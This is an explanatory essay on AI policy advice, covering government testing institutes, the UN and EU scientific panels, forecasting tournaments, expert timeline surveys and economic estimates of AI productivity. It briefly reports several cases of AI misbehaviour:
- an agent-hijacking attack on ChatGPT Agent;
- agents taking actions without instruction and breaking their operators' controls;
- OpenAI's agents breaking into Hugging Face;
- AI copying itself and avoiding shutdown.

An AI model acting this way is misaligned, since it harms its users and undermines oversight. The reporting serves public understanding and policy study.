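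In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product released that July that can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. The British institute tested the product's safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to engineering changes.

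These results had an effect because they went to the people who could change the product. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself, and a company made the decisions, not a minister. Government decisions can be much harder to trace to a test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) attribute both the order and its reversal to executive discretion. They don't connect either to a test by CAISI, even though CAISI is part of the same department.

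### American advice after the summer of 2026

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The American institute has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the administration hired one and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The institute still had no permanent head in early November.

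By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. On 16 October, CAISSI did publish guidance with two security agencies, listing ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's rules or controls. They draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing advanced models, but legislators can't learn from them how any particular model performed.

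Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both effects are possible, but when an institute doesn't publish its test results, outsiders can't check whether anyone has softened them.

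On 4 October, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and a senior defence research official (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The vice president and the treasury secretary will also take part (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force is a committee of office-holders, not a scientific panel. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

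The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Clayton has already taken a position on one of the main questions, telling CNBC in September that no American should think a pause in development was a good strategy, because other countries would carry on.

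Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who held the informal title of AI czar before Clayton, co-chairs the council. Sacks still advises the president on AI, as does Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose sales depend on how much companies spend on AI. Lawyers and investors can advise on regulation and markets, but they will need CAISSI or the developers for evidence about what the models can do.

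### Three independent panels

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The UN General Assembly established its own panel in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The EU has a scientific panel under the AI Act, its main law on AI, and the European Commission sought 60 experts for it.

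| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Review research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year, excluding military uses | Advise regulators on general-purpose AI and alert them to dangerous models |
| Appointment | The chair has the final say on the writers; governments nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission selects the experts |
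| Drafting | Writers draft and the advisers comment | Members draft and review, with no UN approval of findings | Experts give opinions and may not take instructions from anyone |
| Disagreement | Seek consensus, and describe open questions in the text | A general note that no member endorses every point | An alert must give reasons, but the Act requires no statement of dissent |

The Safety Report involves governments without giving them a veto. Its first advisory panel had 32 members, including nominees of countries invited to the Bletchley summit and representatives of the EU and UN, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, a secretariat collects the panel's comments, coordinates the changes and advises the chair on making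 the text suitable for policymakers. The interim report of May 2024 described questions on which its contributors disagreed, including how likely some extreme risks were, which is more informative for a minister than vague wording that everyone could accept.

The UN chose the members of its panel more publicly. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States still objected to what its representative called the "nontransparent way" of choosing them, Inquirer Plus reported, and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The objection about authority seems misplaced, since the panel can't set rules or recommend particular policies. The complaint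 about selection has more merit, because Secretary-General António Guterres described the review of candidates as independent, but the three bodies that carried it out all belong to the UN system.

The EU panel is the only one of the three with a formal role in enforcing a law. If its experts suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then use its powers under the AI Act to demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. The experts must be independent of the companies that provide AI systems and must publish declarations of interests.

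Members of the UN panel must also disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel's first report contained no individual declarations. They also criticise how the report handled disagreement. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. Tucker and colleagues instead found a smoothed consensus, with the single caveat that no member endorses every point. Forty experts will always disagree about something, so a government learns almost nothing from this caveat. It would help to know, for example, whether three members or twenty doubted a claim about loss of control, and why.

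One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. She and her colleagues want the panel to publish how it resolves disputes and to set out competing views with the evidence for each.

### How many members are not technologists

The question of which disciplines to include arises for AI panels, as it did for pandemic advisory groups. For the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the short biographies in *Panel Members* allow a rough count of members from the social sciences, philosophy and ethics. The count includes anyone whose biography shows that one of these subjects, including economics, is their main field or a former profession, but not people who study the social effects of AI from a computer science post.

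Three of the 40 members qualify. Leslie Teo was chief economist at GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, but now leads AI product development. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights in the digital world. Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna, who works on the philosophy of technology and AI ethics, is the panel's only philosopher and only ethicist. A looser rule would add Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, and Andrei Neznamov, who works on AI governance and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Some of the computer scientists would also count if doing research on society were enough to qualify.

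Most of the panel's other members are computer scientists or engineers. That suits a report on what AI systems can do, but the panel's first report covered seven domains, including economic implications, human rights and democracy, and cultural and individual flourishing. One former chief economist can't represent the range of economists' views on jobs or growth. The panel may consult outside experts informally, which could fill some gaps, but those experts don't decide what goes into the report.

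In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. They outnumber the economist, the social scientist and the philosopher combined. The members' biographies list people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke's count leaves out companies elsewhere, such as the Russian bank Sberbank, where panel member Neznamov is a managing director.

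The senior advisers for the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report included people from other disciplines, among them the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Senior advisers comment on a text that others write, so their presence doesn't show how much influence they had. The EU panel's selection rules call for scientific or technical expertise in AI, so a machine-learning researcher can qualify more easily than an economist who is new to the subject.

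### Government ownership or scientific speed

Diplomats and researchers often compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025). Scientists assess the evidence and write the IPCC's reports, while governments help to choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The main advantage is that governments will find it awkward to reject the findings at the next negotiation after approving every line of the summary.

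Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and the equivalent biodiversity panel's at three. He says the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. These longer cycles allow more extensive review of drafts than is possible for an annual report on AI.

A cycle that long would be useless for reporting what AI systems can do. If an AI report on the IPCC's timetable had come out in December 2026, governments would have agreed on its questions in about 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games rose so fast in 2026 that a sentence saying AI was weak at such games could have become false while officials were still negotiating it.

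Even a yearly report can miss important events. The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and later that month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report* web page. The panel can publish thematic briefs in between, but Oweke warns that these get less scientific scrutiny.

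Climate scientists also have public access to much of their basic evidence, such as temperature records, whereas AI developers hold many of the most important results on AI. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report warns about developers assessing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Published results from national institutes would help with this problem, which is another reason to regret CAISSI's silence. Giving the panel more time, or governments more control of its text, would not solve it.

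Governments disagreed about their own role in the UN panel when they negotiated it. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the result as a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. The members were free to choose their method, but they had to work it out while producing their first report in about four months.

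Independence from governments also gives the scientists more room to follow their own priorities. Tucker and colleagues object that the report puts catastrophic risk from the most advanced systems ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They think this emphasis resembles the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they do not question those members' integrity. Catastrophic risk may well deserve the most attention, but the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics. A government mainly worried about AI that works badly in its national language could reasonably ask why it should accept the panel's ranking.

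The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed dividing the work between the UN and a separate body led by independent scientists. The UN would run a broad process shaped by the concerns of many countries and report every few years, while the separate body would publish a narrow report on the risks of advanced AI every year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise inside the UN. An advisory council would approve the experts, and working groups would publish preliminary reports twice a year, before the main expert committee finished consulting on them.

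The current arrangement only partly resembles the Carnegie plan. The UN panel covers a broad subject but must report every year, and the Safety Report covers a narrower one. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-leads the UN panel, whose members include Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who advised on the 2025 Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence for a minister than agreement between fully independent ones.

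Dividing the work still seems the better design. Governments need to take responsibility for decisions about how to share computing power or protect workers, and those decisions can be made more slowly. Governments gain little from negotiating the wording of a test result, and the delay could make the result worthless.

### What national AI strategies reveal about methods

Governments were publishing national AI strategies long before these panels existed. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, looked for eight foresight methods in a set of these documents. Expert panels were much more common than Delphi studies, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's responses.

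| Method | Share of strategies | Number, if the sample is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 80% | 16 |
| Horizon scanning | 65% | 13 |
| Scenarios | 55% | 11 |
| Technology roadmaps | 45% | 9 |
| Trend extrapolation | 40% | 8 |
| Participatory workshops | 35% | 7 |
| Delphi studies | 25% | 5 |
| Cross-impact analysis (how one development would affect the chances of others) | 20% | 4 |

The preprint's text gives the sample as "15-20" strategies, but its table lists 20 countries, and its percentages are all multiples of five, which also suggests 20. Each strategy therefore accounts for five percentage points in a result. The two researchers chose countries to cover different regions and styles of government, so the percentages aren't estimates for all 60 or more countries with AI strategies.

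They also counted a method when a document seemed to use it without naming it. Two coders agreed fairly well on what they found, but a committee that met twice and a standing scientific council could both have counted as an expert panel. The documents also cannot show whether ministers followed the experts' advice or had already made up their minds.

The strategies in the table date from 2017 to 2021, although the paper describes trends up to 2025. They all predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of governments' habits than of how governments now get advice on advanced AI. Governments tended to ask a group of experts for their opinion. None of the eight categories covers forecasts from people chosen for a measured record of accuracy.

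## What AI researchers and trained forecasters can and cannot predict

Governments usually ask experts what AI will do next, but they could also ask superforecasters, people chosen for their measured accuracy at forecasting, whatever their field. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but both groups greatly underestimated it. A minister cannot judge from either group's record whether to believe its estimates for the end of the century.

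### What AI researchers know first-hand

People who train and test advanced AI know which methods they used to build a model, which tests they ran and where it failed. They can often explain why a score rose. If GPT-6.2 Astra kept misreading scanned tables in the insurer's trial, a researcher could suggest likely causes and design a test to tell them apart.

When AI will gain a particular ability also depends on things that researchers can't learn from their own work, such as how much investors will spend and what regulators will allow. The effects on society, as in the insurer's case, depend largely on people outside the laboratory.

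Researchers also get little practice at long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), and nobody can have one until AGI arrives.

Experts with similar knowledge also disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research, in which AI systems would improve AI, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewees disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading developers.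 The developers' staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but their careers depend on the technology's success.

### How to score a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − outcome)². Here p is the forecaster's probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

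In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that three years earlier, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. On a squared-error scale, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84. Both scores are very poor, since a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

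Forecasters get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to look more decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.25.

One bad score proves little, because events with a probability of 2.3% do sometimes happen. A board comparing advisers needs many questions and should ask everyone the same ones, since some are much easier than others. It may also see scores on the Brier Index, which the institute introduced in March 2026. Higher scores on this index are better, and a forecaster who always guesses 50% scores 50%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.

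### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts, though a later post by the institute swaps the two numbers. The 172 questions covered AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and related subjects.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in teams that combined the two. In the fourth stage, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

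By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four tests of AI, with the Brier score in brackets.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% (0.62) | 9.3% (0.82) |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% (0.56) | 7.2% (0.86) |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% (0.32) | 20.1% (0.64) |
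| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 8.6% (0.84) | 2.3% (0.95) |

The experts did better on all four, but they still gave every result less than an even chance.

Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI are therefore weak evidence that experts forecast better in general.

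Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores were), which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but there is no sign that it beat the trend rule. The newsletter writer who extended the line on the ARC-AGI-3 chart was using the trend rule.

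### Why the two sides disagree about extinction

The median domain expert in the tournament put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups had four months to debate the question and were offered money for persuading others, but neither changed the other's estimates much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

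The choice of participants may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many members of that movement worry about extinction. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Readers quote these figures in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, where former participants also criticise the format. Participants argued in written comment threads with people they mostly knew only by username, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week.

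Participants also had no way to find out who was right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The 2025 results support the warning, since the participants whose short-run forecasts were most accurate were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others. A board therefore can't use a good three-year record to decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe.

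In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were worried about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

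Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause of their disagreement. Both sides also expected powerful AI, giving a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that, averaged over both possible answers, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, though one particular answer could move people much further. Most of the disagreement will therefore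 probably remain after 2030.

Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group began from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. They were closer on the chance of very bad outcomes, including extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years. The worried group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

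The institute picked people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried ones, so neither group represents its profession. But the sceptics' comments are useful to decision-makers. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. A minister who agrees with them can act before settling on an exact probability.

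### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, drawn from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In the first three surveys, the professions differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. This may not contradict the divide between academics and developers' staff in the interviews by Field and colleagues, because those interviews concerned explosive growth in particular and only 20 panel members worked for the five leading AI companies that the institute lists.

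The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AGI. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of 2065 or later, and a minister should take those dates as seriously as the median.

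Another question in the same survey could be checked much sooner. It concerned the length of software tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time, which METR measures by how many hours the tasks take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

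Superforecasters were further behind than the experts in 2022, but they now expect slightly faster progress than the experts on AGI and METR's measure. They remain more cautious on other questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' progress in two years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

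The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's next survey, which used conditional forecasts (forecasts that apply only if a stated event happens). The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| If AI progress to 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
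| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are more useful than a single probability because a government can use them to decide which development to watch. But they don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world in which progress happened to be slow might differ in many other ways from one in which governments had forced it to slow.

### How wording moves the answer by decades

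AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. It asks some of them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every occupation. The table gives the year by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each milestone being reached.

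| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave the later dates for occupations. The 2017 date was 122 years from the time of the survey. The 2024 results and the dates for tasks come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

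An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers who ran the surveys don't fully understand why people answer as they do. One possible reason is that, in 2023 at least, people who were asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, which may have brought difficult cases to mind.

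Other choices affect the date too. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some respondents a year and asked for a probability, and gave others a probability and asked for a year. Each answer consists of only a few such points, so analysts have to fit a curve to them and then combine thousands of curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that set a lower bar, requiring machines only to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A briefing that put its date beside the others would make a difference in definition look like a change in researchers' views.

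Estimates of danger also vary with the wording of the question. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the mean was 18.3%. Only 10% of the researchers invited replied, and Portfolio notes that staff at leading developers are probably under-represented. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave about 3%, but they were estimating the chance of extinction alone. The two groups differed in other ways, so wording may explain only part of the difference.

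*International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), a press release about a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reports that 272 experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continue. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or comparable harm, while the institute's panel required roughly 800 million deaths. This difference helps explain why the study's results sound far more alarming than the panel's. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert estimate was 62%.

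The format in which people express a probability can change their estimate. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament surveyed the public, people who gave odds such as "1 in 1,000" estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than those who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody in that discussion could cite a test of it.

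Careful researchers also make wording mistakes. The institute at first reported that its experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" and still think it had almost no chance of being the most popular answer. The institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out.

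Whether a forecast comes true can also depend on its wording. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive didn't count because both models were already public, but a company that depended on either model would still have lost access.

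### What a board can take from each group

The insurer's directors should ask a researcher or tester about GPT-6.2 Astra, the system they are buying. That person can explain how it is likely to fail, which tests would reveal the failures and what the next version might change. The directors shouldn't treat the same person's guess about 2035 as expert knowledge.

Superforecasters are more useful for questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as whether OpenAI will replace the model before the contract ends or whether a regulator will demand human checks on refused claims. The directors should write each question so precisely that two people reading the news later would agree on the answer, then put it to several forecasters, some of whom know the subject, and take the median of their forecasts. They should also ask what the current trend implies, and have anyone whose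 forecast departs from it explain why.

AI researchers and trained forecasters have both underestimated AI progress in recent years, so a forecast that a capability is five years away is a poor reason to leave it out of a contract. Directors could ask what terms they would want if the capability arrived next spring.

No group has shown that it can reliably estimate the date of AGI or the chance of extinction. A government can still use the range of opinion to decide what to prepare for, and the reasons behind those opinions to decide what to monitor. Whether AGI arrives in 2040 or 2060 hardly matters to an insurer that signs a two-year contract and keeps the right to end it when the AI model changes.

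## What economists add

A tester can tell the insurer's directors how accurately GPT-6.2 Astra reads files, but the directors also need to know how much the company would save by using it. Economists work from the model's capabilities to their consequences, asking which tasks it can do, how much it saves on each, how quickly staff will adopt it, what else slows the work, and who gains or loses.

Suppose the claims handlers spend 40% of their time extracting figures, and the model halves that time. They could then process 25% more claims. But if a doctor must approve every claim and already has a backlog, customers will wait as long as before. The insurer could instead cut some of the handlers' jobs. The savings would then go to shareholders, unless competition forced the company to pass them on to customers.

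### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, applied this reasoning to the whole American economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. To do this, he multiplied the affected tasks' share of the economy by their average cost saving. If a task makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.1%.

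Acemoglu started from ratings suggesting that AI could do most of the work in 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of these, so AI would affect 0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 4.6% of tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs by about 27%, and labour made up 53.5% of the cost of the work, so the average cost saving was 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

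The result changes in proportion to each input. The 40% figures in the table for exposure and labour saving come from Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The 10% saving is near the bottom of the range in the experiments Arnon lists, and the 50% figure is only an illustration.

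| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI can do most of the work in 40% of tasks, not 19.9% | 1.3% |
| Companies automate 50% of those tasks, not 23% | 1.4% |
| Labour saving of 40%, not 27% | 1.0% |
| Labour saving of 10%, not 27% | 0.24% |
| All three higher figures together | 4.3% |

Arnon's exposure figure is twice Acemoglu's, although both economists used the same ratings. The raters sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. They gave the middle group, where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, a score of 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do 50% of the work, and left the group out. The economists mostly disagreed about how to read the scale, but a minister who saw only the two results might think they disagreed about AI.

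The 23% is probably the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, and a company may find it much cheaper to adapt a language model to a new task than to build a system that interprets images.

In October 2026, Acemoglu repeated his forecast that AI would add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years. GDP can rise more than productivity because companies also invest in new equipment. He called the estimate that AI would take over about 5% of work "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. Inc. Russia reports that he now justifies the 5% by pointing to the slow spread of electricity and computers. He concedes that AI models have improved faster than he expected but sees few applications that companies can easily adopt.

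### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products and new kinds of work. An accountant in 1980 could have estimated how much time spreadsheets would save on arithmetic, but not how many extra calculations people would choose to do. Arnon lists new products, new tasks and changes in quality among the things his own estimate omits.

The calculation also leaves out AI's effect on research. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, criticises Acemoglu for dismissing this in a single sentence. Cheaper claims handling raises output once, whereas faster research could raise growth every year. The post argues that even a modest shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth.

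Many growth economists reply that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI makes half of a research project instantaneous and people must still do the other half at their old speed, the project goes only twice as fast. If people do only a tenth of the work, it goes ten times as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several such models. In most, hard-to-improve tasks hold growth back, but in one, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation spreads quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast automation will shrink the share of work that only people can do.

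A third objection is that AI can now do more than it could in the experiments Acemoglu used. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran his multiplication with newer results from consultants, data analysts and managers, and got a gain of about 20% over a decade. That looks too high, because the preprint uses a 175% increase in workers' productivity where Acemoglu used a 27% labour saving. A labour saving can't exceed 100%, and a worker who produces 2.75 times as much in an hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by about 64%. With Acemoglu's other inputs, a 64% saving gives a gain of about 1.6%. Even 175% would give only 4.3%, so the preprint must also assume that companies automate far more than 23% of the tasks AI can do.

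Arnon forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. He adds an adoption curve based on earlier technologies, and the boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but reached a much higher figure, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives their estimate as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, which is roughly 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's annual figure.

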